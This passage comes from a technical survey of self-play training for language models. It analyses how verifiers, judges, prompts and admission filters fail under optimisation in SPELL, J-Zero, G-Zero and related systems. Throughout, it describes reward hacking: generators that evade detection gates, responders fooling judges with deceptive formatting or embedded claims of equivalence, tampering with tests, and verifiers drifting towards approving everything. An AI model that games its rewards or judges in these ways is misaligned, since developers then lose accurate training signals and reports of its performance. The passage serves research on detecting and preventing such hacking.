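A four-four tie counts as a no, which slightly favours rejection. If the verifier approves a particular wrong answer about 57% of the time, training pushes it equally towards yes and no on average. Training tends to raise approval rates above that point and lower those below it. This assumes that the judgments are independent and that the system trains on every vote. The judge in Zhou's arithmetic experiment started above this point, accepting about 65% of wrong answers, though its task was harder than that of SPELL's verifier because it had no reference answer.

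SPELL's verifier probably drifted towards yes because of how the responder is trained. The voting arithmetic doesn't explain the drift, since ties favour no. When the verifier wrongly accepts an answer such as 9%, the responder earns a reward and writes more answers of that kind, so the verifier judges more answers that it tends to accept. When the verifier rejects an answer, the responder usually writes fewer like it. Every judgment also ends in either yes or no, so training the verifier to output yes for one answer can easily make yes more likely for others.

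If the verifier approves everything, the whole system stops learning. All eight answers to every question earn a reward of 1, so SPELL drops them from the batch. The questioner's reward for difficulty is zero because every success rate is 1. The verifier's judgments are unanimous, so their advantages are also zero, and no update can make the verifier stricter again.

### What happens to a conflict

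The check applies to groups, each made up of one answer and its eight judgments. SPELL keeps a group for training the verifier if the majority vote and cover exact match agree on whether to accept the answer. It keeps only a sample of the groups where they disagree, "to match the number of questions".

Nothing in the published description suggests that SPELL corrects the conflicting groups it keeps. The verifier is still rewarded for agreeing with its own majority, and the algorithm leaves this step to a sampling function that refers back to the same rule. The appendix gives no other reward, although it describes the check as aligning the verifier's judgments with the rule, which could imply correction. In their code summary, Yang and colleagues also describe a verifier that trains for self-consistency. So if the group for 9% survives the sampling, it still trains the verifier to output "yes".

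It is also unclear how many conflicting groups remain after sampling. A batch of 128 questions produces 1,024 groups, one for each answer. If SPELL keeps up to 128 conflicting groups, the limit matters only if more than one answer in eight causes a conflict. But the limit might instead apply to all the verifier's groups together. Yang and colleagues say that sampling leaves roughly one-eighth of the outputs from all three roles, or about 1,170 of 9,344. Even if all of these were judgments, they would form only 146 groups. The verifier therefore trains on at most about one group in seven, and an unknown share of those are conflicts.

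Dropping a conflict can be better than correcting it, because the rule also makes mistakes. Take the previous section's invented example of 100 answers, 25 of them right, in which the rule rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the verifier errs 10% of the time either way. Three ways of labelling the verifier's training data then compare as follows:

| Label for the verifier's training | Groups used | Wrong labels |
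|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | 100 | 10 |
| The majority vote, but only where it matches the rule | 83 | 0.9 |
| The rule's result | 100 | 8.8 |

The vote and the rule conflict on 17 answers, and the rule is wrong on almost half of those. Relabelling them to match the rule would therefore replace many of the verifier's mistakes with the rule's. Leaving them out reduces the share of wrong labels to about 1%. SPELL keeps some of them, so its share of wrong labels would be higher.

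The low figure depends on the two judges making different mistakes. If the responder lists "9%, 10%, 11% or 12%" and both judges accept the list, the mistake stays in the training data. The check also doesn't affect the responder's reward. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts still receives a reward of 1, even if SPELL then excludes the judgments from the verifier's training.

### From checkable questions to the rest

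The rule is reliable for multiple-choice questions and for many numerical answers, but much less reliable for open questions, where a right answer can take many forms. Yang and colleagues intend the verifier to learn careful comparison where the rule is reliable and to apply that skill where it isn't. They note that the developers of Kimi K2, another language model, use a similar method.

Some transfer is plausible because in both cases the verifier decides whether two short answers mean the same thing. Learning to check every digit should also help it compare names and dates.

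But the check also filters out many of the most useful training examples for the verifier. According to the method section, SPELL compares the vote with the rule for every answer, whatever the task. It doesn't first separate checkable questions from uncheckable ones. If the reference answer is "12%" and the responder writes "twelve per cent", the rule rejects the answer, so SPELL may drop the group when the verifier correctly accepts it and keeps the group when the verifier wrongly rejects it. Every yes vote that passes the check is for an answer containing the exact reference text, so the verifier could learn to accept only identical wording.

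A direct test would measure the verifier's accuracy on open questions before and after training, using human-labelled answers. Yang and colleagues report the whole system's scores and how often the verifier disagrees with the rule, but neither measures the verifier's accuracy.

### Ablations of the verifier's training

Three of SPELL's ablations, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, change how the verifier learns or votes:

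| Version | DocMath | Frames | Three pooled multi-hop tests | LongBench-V2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPELL | 45.8 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 47.2 |
| Verifier not trained | 45.1 | 48.2 | 61.4 | 32.6 | 46.8 |
| One judgment per answer | 45.5 | 48.1 | 61.9 | 30.7 | 46.6 |
| Verifier trained without the check | 46.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The score was 46.8 with an untrained verifier, 45.7 when the verifier was trained without the check, and 47.2 when it was trained with the check. The check therefore adds 1.5 points when the verifier learns from its own votes, but 1.1 of those points only offset the loss that training causes. A developer who left the verifier untrained would lose at most 0.4 points and wouldn't need the check.

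Even the 0.4-point difference is doubtful, because two runs of the same system can differ by that much, and the Frames score fell by 1.5 points while the other three rose. The harm from unchecked training is larger but also uneven. Compared with the untrained verifier's scores, those after unchecked training were 3.7 points lower on the pooled tests, 1.3 lower on LongBench-V2 and 1.1 lower on Frames, but 1.5 higher on DocMath. Repeated runs would show whether the ranking of the three versions is stable.

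It is not entirely clear what "not trained" means here. The three roles share parameters, so if the researchers only left the judgments out of the updates, the verifier still changed whenever the questioner or the responder was updated. A separate frozen copy would have stayed the same, making it a better test of whether a fixed judge is good enough.

The run without the check also doesn't reproduce the failure that motivated the check. Its final score is 7.5 points above the untrained model's. If the verifier had approved everything early on, the responder would have had nothing to learn from, so the verifier either never reached that state or reached it late. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the verifier accepted wrong answers in this run. They would need that count, from a longer run, to support the claim that the check prevents self-delusion.

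Voting seems to matter little, since using a single judgment instead lowered the score by only 0.6 points. If each judgment were independently right 80% of the time, a vote of eight would accept about 94% of right answers and reject about 99% of wrong ones, and one would expect a larger loss without it. But the eight judgments come from the same model and prompt, so they probably tend to be right or wrong together, and extra ones then add little. A single judgment also has no majority to match and no group to compare it with, so unless the researchers sampled extra judgments for training, the verifier in this version was untrained too. In that case, voting itself accounts for only the 0.2 points between 46.6 and 46.8.

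Yang and colleagues say the losses were small because the model was already competent at verification, which they regard as the simpler task. This explanation fits the numbers well, but it fits less well with their conclusion that signals from checkable tasks "calibrate and strengthen" the verifier on other tasks, since a verifier without that training did almost as well.

### A stronger judge in place of the rule

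The average stayed at 47.2 when gpt-oss-120b replaced the rule and the model kept its own verifier. This suggests that the rule's rejection of paraphrases was not holding the verifier back. Because gpt-oss-120b also helps to grade most of the final tests, any bias in that grading should have favoured the version trained on its verdicts.

The outside judge alone reached 46.7, while the text-matching rule and an untrained 7-billion-parameter verifier together reached 46.8. A small model and a simple rule therefore seem to do about as well as a much larger judge at comparing short answers with a reference.

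Yang and colleagues take the unchanged average as a sign that the model can learn "semantic verification through self-play without external supervision". The experiment supports the weaker claim that the model can verify well enough for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do so during self-play. The quality of the reference answers may be another limit, and a better judge doesn't improve it.

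### Why disagreement with the rule fell

Yang and colleagues attribute the falling disagreement between the verifier and the rule mainly to the verifier aligning with the rule. Such alignment could mean that the verifier's judgment improved or that it learned the rule's mistakes. Disagreement could also have fallen without any change in the verifier.

Better judgment by the verifier could lower disagreement only as far as the rule's own error rate. With the invented rates above, the vote and the rule disagree on 17 of 100 answers. A perfect verifier would still disagree with the rule on 8.8, because the rule is wrong that often. If disagreement fell below that rate, the verifier would have to share some of the rule's mistakes. People could estimate the rule's error rate by marking a few hundred answers by hand.

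The verifier may also have learned to imitate the rule by rejecting paraphrases that it used to accept. It can't have matched the rule completely from the start, because it would then have added nothing, and the full system scored 3.2 points higher than the version with only the rule. It could still have come to match the rule later in training.

A third explanation is that the answers became easier to match. The questioner may have written more questions with short, fixed answers, or the responder may have learned to use the exact form of the reference, which the rule always rewards.

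To separate these explanations, researchers could save the answers and the verifier from early and late in training and test them in different combinations:

| Explanation | Late verifier on early answers | Late verifier on correct paraphrases | Early verifier on late answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgment | disagrees less with the rule | accepts as many or more | no change |
| Imitation of the rule | disagrees less with the rule | accepts fewer | no change |
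| Answers easier to match | no change | no change | disagrees less with the rule |

Several of these changes could be made together, and comparing the combinations would show how much each contributes. The test takes little compute because the verifier reads only short answers. Only the correct paraphrases need human labels.

### Labels that don't come from the judge

SPELL's check still uses the verifier's own vote as the label and only determines which votes to trust. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST and Google DeepMind, instead produces answers whose relative quality is known beforehand. Its system has a separate questioner, responder and judge. The judge is a reward model that scores each response, so it can be used for open-ended tasks without reference answers.

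In J-Zero, the questioner gets a higher reward when the responder's average score is low, with deductions for repetition and bad formatting. Rewarding low scores would encourage impossible tasks, much as in the basic version of Language Self-Play. J-Zero therefore trains the responder only on the tasks where its scores vary most, which excludes tasks on which every response is equally bad.

After each round, the judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the responder and the questioner answer the same task, and the label marks the responder's answer as better because only the responder has trained to answer well. In the second, the questioner splits a task into smaller ones, the responder solves each, and the questioner combines the results. The label marks this combined answer as better than one the responder wrote in a single attempt.

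The judge then minimises

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the judge gives the better answer 1.0 and the worse one 1.5. The difference is −0.5, σ is about 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. With the scores the other way round, the loss would be 0.47. The update pushes harder on the pair that the judge got wrong, and it pushes towards the label. In SPELL's five-to-three example, the push goes towards the judge's own mistake.

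These labels are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. The questioner and the responder start from the same model, so their answers may hardly differ early in training. Combining partial solutions can also introduce contradictions. If combined answers tend to be longer, the judge could learn to prefer length, which the responder would then exploit. Chu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of pairs are reliable at different stages of training and so complement each other.

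Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared J-Zero with R-Zero and G-Zero. J-Zero's average was 4.2 points higher on eleven tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on three without. These margins don't isolate the effect of training the judge, because J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an outside reward model that already predicts human preferences. In an ablation, overall performance was better when the judge kept learning than when it was frozen. They identify the judge's continued learning as the main reason J-Zero improved for at least ten iterations.

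J-Zero's judge and SPELL's verifier have different tasks, which may explain why training the verifier made almost no difference in SPELL. SPELL's verifier decides whether answers such as "twelve per cent" and "12%" match, which doesn't get harder as the responder improves. J-Zero's judge has to choose the better of two responses, such as essays, and as both improve, a frozen judge may eventually be unable to tell them apart. J-Zero also ran for longer, so a frozen judge had more time to start limiting the responder.

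### Training a detector against its own forger

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims to train the judge itself, a detector that decides whether a document supports a claim. A generator, which starts from the same base model, writes unsupported claims that are hard to detect. The detector first learns from human-labelled examples, and then the two take turns training.

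As in J-Zero, the labels come from how the text was made. Everything the generator writes counts as unsupported, while the base model writes the supported examples. The detector earns 1 when its verdict matches the label. The generator's reward comes from ten attempts by the detector:

generator's reward = 1 − detection rate, or 0 if the detector never succeeds

With this reward alone, the generator learned to cheat by simply writing true claims. Suppose the document says that a bridge opened in 1932 and the question asks when it opened. If the generator truthfully writes 1932, the detector might wrongly flag the claim once in ten attempts, which gives the generator a reward of 0.9. The true claim then enters the training data labeled "unsupported", and the detector loses reward whenever it judges the claim correctly.

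To prevent this, the system rewards the generator only if a response passes at least one of two gates. A response passes the first gate if it does not contain the correct answer, which comes from an existing question-answering dataset. This check reverses cover exact match and has the same weakness with paraphrases, so a model also looks for other forms of the answer. A response passes the second gate if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. For example, "1934" passes the first gate, and "It opened in 1932 and was the work of Thomas Reed" passes the second if the question and documents don't mention Reed.

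The generator then learned to get through the gates by refusing to answer or writing something meaningless, which passed the first gate because the correct answer was missing. The researchers added a penalty of −1 for such responses, using keywords to detect refusals and the base model to detect meaningless answers. They report that ablations confirm these safeguards suppress the hacking. They also report that, with the full method, a small model matches or beats much larger ones on two sets of detection tests, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact.

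Each safeguard here blocks a trick that the researchers had already seen, and the second trick appeared only after they had blocked the first. New tricks may also get past SPELL's check, since its developers tested it for only about seventy updates.

SPELL could also use known labels with fairly little effort. Given the reference answer "12%", a program could generate "twelve per cent" as a correct answer and "21%" as an incorrect one. The verifier would then train on paraphrases without relying on its own vote, and similar examples held out of training would show whether it was becoming too lenient or too strict.

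### Training without a verifier

Training without a verifier avoids the risk of having one that approves everything. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way on open-ended questions. The questioner writes a question and a hint. The responder answers once without the hint and once with it, then trains by direct preference optimization to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. It should gradually learn to write such answers without the hint.

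The questioner's reward measures how much the hint changes the responder's view of its own unaided answer:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

If each token had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ would be log(0.5 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.22. A hint that contains nothing new to the responder leaves the probabilities unchanged, so δ is zero. A large δ is supposed to mean that the question was hard and the hint was useful.

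The measure can also be gamed, so G-Zero subtracts penalties for repeated questions and for hints longer than 200 characters. The penalty for a 500-character hint is 0.09. Averaging over tokens keeps the questioner from gaining just by prompting long answers. In a sample of 1,824 cases, longer answers tended to have lower δ, with a rank correlation of −0.41.

But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a false hint can change it as much as a true one. If the question is why a company's revenue grew, a hint that it bought a competitor makes the original answer less likely whether or not the purchase happened. If the purchase is invented, the responder still learns to prefer the answer that includes it. G-Zero trains only on the half of the pairs with the lower δ, partly because very large shifts can destabilise training. This may remove some of the wildest hints, but it doesn't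 test whether the remaining ones are true.

For a simplified version of the method, Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a model close to the best possible, provided that the questions are varied enough. The remaining gap includes a term that grows with the square root of the noise from wrongly labelled pairs. The proof therefore also assumes that answers with hints are usually better, which a verifier would otherwise have to establish.

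The reported gains include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 on AIME 2025, although the second is fewer than two of that test's 30 problems. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the baselines, including G-Zero, got worse after two iterations. That comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, but one would expect a decline if wrong hints accumulate. Checking a sample of hints from each round would show whether wrong hints are accumulating.

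## Prompts for asking and for judging

SPELL uses one set of parameters for all three roles, so only the prompt determines whether the model writes a question, answers one or compares two answers. The prompt also specifies the output format, which a program must be able to read, and sets standards for a good question or judgment. The reward enforces some of these standards, but the rest appear only in the prompt, so the model can stop following them during training without losing reward.

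SPELL has ten prompt templates: six for the questioner, three for the responder and one for the verifier. The questioner has two templates for each of three task types, one with a history memory and one without. Yang and colleagues adapted these six from the guidelines for LongBench-V2's question writers. They count the templates among their four essential components but report no ablation of them. The closest is the run without the history memory, which changes more than the template.

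### Instructions to the questioner

The request for new and harder questions is the only instruction that Yang and colleagues present as a defence against reward hacking. The purpose of the other instructions is fairly easy to infer. The table covers the template for open questions.

| Instruction | Failure it addresses | Enforcement outside the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Put the question and answer in JSON, a format that programs can read | SPELL can't extract the question | A reward of −1 |
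| Don't refer to "Article 1" or "Article 2" | The responder sees a different set of documents | Indirect, since such a question may be too hard to answer |
| Ask for one clear, factual answer | Several answers are defensible | None |
| Keep the answer within 20 tokens | Long answers are hard to compare | Unclear, since an overlong answer may not count as a formatting error |
| Combine information from all the documents | The responder only has to look up one fact | Partial, with a reward of −0.5 if the responder needs no documents |
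| Derive the answer step by step | The reference answer is wrong | None |
| With a memory, write a much harder and fundamentally different question | The questioner repeats trivial questions | Partial, since SPELL rewards middling difficulty but not novelty |

The derivation may help even though SPELL doesn't check it. The questioner writes it before the question and answer, so the model can work through the calculation before it gives an answer. But SPELL takes only the question and answer from the output, so a questioner whose derivation cites a nonexistent table loses no reward as long as about half of the responder's answers succeed.

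The questioner often can't realistically follow the instruction to combine all the documents. A prompt with a full memory contains about 14 different documents from a typical cluster of general texts, and a question that draws on all of them would be extremely contrived. The penalty doesn't enforce the instruction either, because a question that needs only one document avoids the penalty.

The template for financial questions requires the answer to be a single non-zero number. Excluding zero suits the text-matching rule, which if applied literally would find a reference answer of 0 inside "2020" or "10%". Almost any response that mentioned a recent year would then earn a reward. The template still allows reference answers of 2 or 5, which carry a similar risk.

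The multiple-choice template has a slot for the correct answer, which SPELL presumably fills with a letter before the questioner sees the prompt. If so, the questioner can't make A the right choice every time, and the responder can't succeed by always answering A. Using a program to choose the letter at random prevents this bias more reliably than instructing the questioner to vary it.

The financial template forbids hypothetical scenarios, but the version for clusters with a memory also suggests "what if" questions as one way to increase difficulty. These instructions are hard to reconcile. A question about next year's profit if costs stayed constant might satisfy both, as long as it uses only figures from the report. When the questioner can't satisfy both, the reward determines which one it learns to follow.

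To test the templates directly, the researchers could replace them with a bare request for a question and an answer in JSON, keeping the memory and all the rewards. They could then count ambiguous questions, one-document questions and wrong reference answers in both versions at several points in training. If the counts differed at first but converged later, the instructions would have mattered mainly as a starting point.

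### Instructions to the verifier

The verifier receives the question and two answers and decides whether the answers are equivalent, without trying to solve the problem. This restriction makes sense because the verifier doesn't see the documents. If it tried to work out a company's revenue growth, it would have to guess, and it might accept 9% because that sounds more plausible than the reference answer of 12%. The drawback is that the verifier doesn't detect when the reference answer is wrong.

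The template also requires the verifier to accept different forms of the same answer, to keep it from rejecting paraphrases. For numbers, it allows a difference of 0.15%. If the reference answer is 48.37, the margin is about 0.07, so the verifier should accept 48.4 and reject 48. A language model may not apply such a narrow margin consistently, but a short program could once it had extracted the two numbers.

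The verifier writes an explanation before its decision, much as the questioner writes a derivation before its question. The verifier's reward depends only on whether its decision matches the majority, so a careless explanation doesn't lower the reward. SPELL doesn't separately reward either role for following its instructions.

SPELL prompts its verifier during training to check whether a response is equivalent to the correct answer, but prompts the outside judge in the final test to check whether the response contains the correct answer. A careful verifier should therefore reject a list of candidate answers that an equally careful judge could accept.

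### How training acts on an instruction

One argument against relying on prompts starts from the update rule. Leaving out details such as averaging over tokens, the update for a single output is

update = advantage × gradient of log π(output | prompt)

where π is the probability that the model gives that output after that prompt. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The advantage depends only on rewards, so if obeying an instruction doesn't affect the reward, the update doesn't favour obedience.

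For example, SPELL's questioner gets a reward of 0.08 for a clear question that seven of eight responses answer correctly, but a reward of 1 for the ambiguous question about revenue growth. The update therefore favours the ambiguous question, even though the prompt forbids ambiguity. SPELL also does not penalise drift from the original model, which might have followed the instruction better.

The prompt still affects how often each kind of output appears before training. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports in a post on its own experiments that the initial frequency of a hack can predict whether it will emerge. But the company found no frequency low enough to be safe, because reinforcement learning also amplified patterns that were almost absent at first, although rare hacks took longer to emerge.

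A good prompt may be enough to prevent a hack in a short training run but fail in a longer one. In a SPELL run of seventy updates, each with a batch of 1,024 responses, a hack that occurs in 1% of responses appears about ten times per batch. If a better prompt lowers the rate to 0.01%, the hack appears about once every ten batches, or about seven times in the run. At one in a million, there is only about a 7% chance that it appears at all.

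A template can also make a hack more common. SPELL's financial template requires the responder to end with "Therefore, the answer is" followed by the answer. If the exploratory runs used the same template, the prompt supplied most of the words for the "The answer is" hack, so the responder didn't have to discover them by chance.

Prime Intellect reports that specifying the intended behaviour in more detail sometimes encouraged reward hacking. One possible reason is that each added requirement makes the intended task harder without making the hack harder. The company also found that hacking was least likely on tasks of moderate difficulty, where honest improvement is a competitive alternative to hacking.

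In SPELL, honest responses could compete with a hack by lowering its advantage. Suppose one of eight responses uses a hack and earns a reward. If four of the other seven succeed honestly, the hacked response gets an advantage of +0.77. If none of the seven does, it gets +2.65. A difficulty reward for the questioner may therefore do more than a longer prompt to stop the responder from hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a prompt can also affect where a learned hack appears. It studies models that solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing code and can cheat by tampering with the test. One experiment used inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. The added sentence was a promise that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, exploited the loophole almost every time during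 training, but almost never once the sentence was removed.

The researchers conclude that the hacking depended on the prompt and hadn't become a general tendency. This could make a finished model safer to use, but it wouldn't protect a self-play loop, because hacked responses would still distort the success rates that the questioner learns from during training.

### When the prompt is part of the reward

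The argument from the update rule applies to instructions for the model in training. It doesn't apply in the same way to a judge's prompt, because that prompt helps to determine the reward:

reward = judge's decision, given the judge's prompt and the response

Suppose the judge's prompt requires every number in an expression to come from a given list. If the judge applies this rule correctly, a response that breaks it gets no reward, and the update then discourages such responses. The rule works because the judge applies it to the responder's output, so the responder doesn't need to see it.

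This defence is most secure when the judge is fixed. The template for SPELL's verifier is part of the responder's reward, but it is only a prompt for the verifier, which is also being trained. That training can weaken the template's effect, and the consistency check is meant to limit this. A frozen judge applies the prompt the same way throughout training, although the responder can still find mistakes in its judgments.

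The questioner's instructions can also affect the reward. Yang and colleagues describe Self-Questioning Language Models, another self-play system from 2025, in which the questioner writes unit tests for its coding questions. These are small programs that check whether a solution works, so instructions about writing them affect how the system marks the responder's code. In SPELL, asking for short reference answers has a similar effect because short answers are easier to compare. But the questioner is also being trained, so its own reward has to favour good tests or good reference answers.

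### Four prompts for one judge

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a judge's prompt in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, it can reach 19 with (7 × 3) − 2. A fixed copy of the same model judged each solution correct or incorrect, and its decisions were the reward.

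Simonds and colleagues compared four prompts for the judge, ranging from simple wording to an explicit version designed to prevent reward hacking. Each had slots for the proposed solution, the target and the list of valid numbers. The wording can matter in Countdown because an expression can reach the target and still break the rules. For example, 5 × 3 + 2 + 2 equals 19 but uses the 2 twice.

A program that checks the arithmetic measured the judge's true negative rate:

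true negative rate = wrong solutions the judge rejects ÷ all wrong solutions

Early in training, the true negative rate was close to its maximum under all four prompts. The responder then learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, and the rate dropped substantially. The judge's rewards diverged from those the program would have given, and the model scored poorly in the final evaluation. The rate didn't drop in this way under the most explicit prompt.

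The judge's parameters didn't change, so the drop must have come from a change in the solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 1% of ordinary mistakes but 80% of mistakes presented in a certain misleading way. If 1% of the wrong solutions are misleading, the judge rejects about 98% of all wrong solutions. If training raises the misleading share to 90%, the same judge rejects only 28%. Testing a judge's prompt on the untrained model's answers therefore gives little evidence of how well the prompt will work later in training.

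With the most explicit prompt, self-judging did about as well as the formal checker. Both improved the model by roughly 20% over the baseline, and rewards and response lengths rose similarly. This is good evidence that the wording of a judge's prompt can determine whether training works. It also counts against the general claim that a prompt can't withstand optimisation, at least for the length of this experiment.

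The experiment doesn't show that a carefully written prompt will usually be enough. Simonds and colleagues developed the prompts step by step on Countdown to reduce wrong acceptances, so the best one drew on earlier failures. Bailey and colleagues refined the Guide's instructions in a similar way for theorem proving. Someone writing a prompt for a new task wouldn't know in advance which loopholes to close.

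Countdown is also unusually easy to judge, because the prompt can list every condition a solution must satisfy and the judge can check each one with simple arithmetic. For an open question about several web pages, "equivalent in meaning" is hard to break down into a list of checks. SPELL's verifier has a reference answer, which makes judging easier, but an explicit prompt can't correct that answer when it is wrong.

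An imperfect judge can still be useful. When Simonds and colleagues trained the same model on simple integration problems, the model improved even though the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. If these mistakes were random, the expected update would be 80% as large as with a perfect judge, according to the formula from Wilson and colleagues. But the judge accepted a gradually larger share of wrong answers during training, which suggests that its mistakes weren't entirely random.

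### Answers written to fool the judge

Simonds and colleagues report that the small judges were highly vulnerable to responses with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. Such responses can fool a judge because a language model reads the answer and its own instructions as one text. A confidently written calculation that ends in the target number may look like a valid solution even if one step is false.

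As a safeguard, the judge in these experiments saw only the part of the response inside the answer tags, so the responder couldn't influence it with comments or explanations elsewhere. A misleading expression inside the tags could still reach the judge. In Countdown, a program could also reject any answer that isn't an arithmetic expression.

SPELL's published algorithm passes the responder's output to the verifier and doesn't mention a step that extracts the final answer. If the verifier receives the full response, a line such as "both answers are equivalent" could make it accept a wrong answer. Nobody has reported this hack in SPELL, but it would be easy to test by adding such lines to wrong answers and counting how many more of them the verifier accepts. Repeating the test during training would show whether the verifier was becoming more susceptible to them.

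A stronger judge seems to need a less carefully worded prompt. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. They found GPT-4o much less sensitive to changes in the prompt and more resistant to hacking than the Qwen judges. The reasoning model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored 42% on the same problems, which suggests that judging a solution can be easier than finding one.

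This comparison is limited because the researchers stopped the run, due to its cost, while the responder was still improving. With more training, the responder might have found hacks that also worked on GPT-4o. In a self-play system, the judge is usually about as capable as the responder, so the result for small judges is more relevant to SPELL than the result for GPT-4o.

The researchers also ran a full loop in which Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the integration problems, solved them and judged its own solutions. It reached 43% on the competition problems, which they report as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. They suspect the fixed judge was preventing further improvement. The qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points and small differences in the score mean little.

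### Varying the questioner's prompt

A questioner whose prompt only asks for varied tasks tends to produce a few familiar types. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the model's tendency to generate highly likely patterns. Their system trains models to use software tools, such as a function that books a restaurant table. The questioner writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it.

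In Tool-R0, a program draws a specification for each task and inserts it into the questioner's prompt. The specification sets the subject area, the type of context, the number of available tools and the number of calls in the answer. One prompt might require a travel task with five tools and two calls, and the next a banking task with three tools and one call. The variety comes from the program, so it doesn't depend on how the questioner interprets an instruction to be creative or diverse.

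SPELL gets some of the same benefit by drawing the documents and the task type at random. In both systems, the questioner could still write very similar questions for different prompts, but it would have to ignore more of each prompt than if all the prompts were identical.

Acikgoz and colleagues also turn several of the prompt's requirements into rewards. The format reward gives one point for including all the required sections, one for a tool menu in valid JSON and one if the correct call can be read. A second reward depends on whether the chosen tool is on the menu, whether the call includes all the required values and whether those values appear in the user's request. The current responder also rates from 1 to 5 how well the request, the tools and the call fit together, and the system converts this rating to a reward between 0 and 1.

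These checks reward the questioner for following the specification, but they also require the values in the call to match words or numbers in the request. If the user asks for "a table for four" and the correct call contains the number 4, a literal check fails. The questioner can avoid this by always writing "4", but that makes the training data slightly less like ordinary speech. These rewards don't separately check the requested subject area, so the questioner's compliance with that part of the specification still depends mainly on the prompt.

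## Filtering questions before training

Tool-R0 lowers the questioner's reward for a task that fails its checks. A system can also use an admission filter, which some papers call a gate, to keep such a task out of the training data. The model then trains only on the questions that pass the filter, and the reward determines how the model changes after answering them.

Rejecting a bad question before training prevents it from changing the responder. Giving the questioner a low reward is not enough, because a single response that happens to match the reference answer can still cause a large update to the responder, as with SPELL's wrong reference answers.

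### Seven runs with and without a filter

Pu and colleagues designed their program-prediction experiment to separate the effects of filters and rewards. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, as both questioner and responder. The questioner writes a Python function and an input, and the responder predicts the output sixteen times. Tasks that pass the filter go into a pool that starts with 32 examples and can hold about 16,000. Each training batch mixes recent tasks with older ones, so a faulty task that passes the filter can appear in many batches.

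The filter admits only programs that give the same output twice. Without it, even programs that crash can enter the pool.

The researchers varied both rewards. The responder's reward for an answer was either 1 if it matched the real output or the share of the sixteen answers that agreed with that answer, so an answer given twelve times earned 0.75. The questioner's reward was one minus the responder's success rate on eight new answers, where success meant matching either the real output or the output the questioner had claimed.

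| Questioner's reward based on | Responder's reward based on | Filter | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real output | real output | yes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| real output | agreement | yes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| claimed output | agreement | yes | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| real output | real output | no | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| claimed output | real output | no | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| real output | agreement | no | 0.002 | 0.38 |
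| claimed output | agreement | no | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, the filter made far more difference than the rewards. With the filter, even a model whose rewards never depended on the real output reached 0.67. The filter still had to run every program, however, which leaves open whether an interpreter counts as outside supervision. Runs with the filter also improved on two tasks that the responder hadn't practised, working out a program's input from its output and writing code from a description, while runs without it collapsed on both.

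Pu and colleagues report one result per combination, for one small model, with no repeated runs or error bars. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.67 and 0.007, but it could easily explain the one between 0.67 and 0.71, so the table doesn't show that rewards based on the real output are better once the filter is in place.

### Two routes to the same collapse

When the responder's reward came from agreement, the model learned to give identical answers whether or not they were right, as in the voting experiments. Pu and colleagues found that once the responder had settled on a wrong consensus, tasks with faulty programs earned higher rewards than clean ones. With the filter, the gap between agreement and accuracy stayed near zero. A plausible reason is that a valid program has one correct output, which separate attempts can each reach by doing the computation. A program that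 crashes has no output to compute, so the answers can agree only through a shared habit.

Training with real outputs failed differently. The pool filled with programs whose outputs were unpredictable, and the responder earned its rewards by luck. For example, if a program prints a random whole number from 1 to 100, the responder can predict it at most about 1% of the time, so the questioner earns about 0.99. A program that prints the contents of a set also earns the questioner a high reward, because their order can change each time Python starts.

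Rewards based on luck explain why the responder stopped learning, but they don't fully explain why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. Since both roles share parameters, training the questioner to write strange programs may also have damaged the responder. Pu and colleagues don't test this, but a run with a separate copy of the model for each role would help show whether it happened.

The filter blocks most of these programs, though running a program twice is a fairly weak test. A program with k equally likely outputs passes with probability 1/k, so the program with 100 possible outputs passes 1% of the time and a coin-toss program passes half the time. With n runs, the coin-toss program passes with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6% for five runs. A program that prints today's date would still nearly always pass.

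### When the questioner knows the real output

The two Python runs that used an agreement reward and no filter both ended near zero, but the model collapsed sooner when the questioner's reward came from the real output than when it came from the questioner's own claim. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute this to the questioner's access to the truth, which leads it to concentrate on clean, well-structured programs, where the responder can most easily reach a consensus, including a wrong one.

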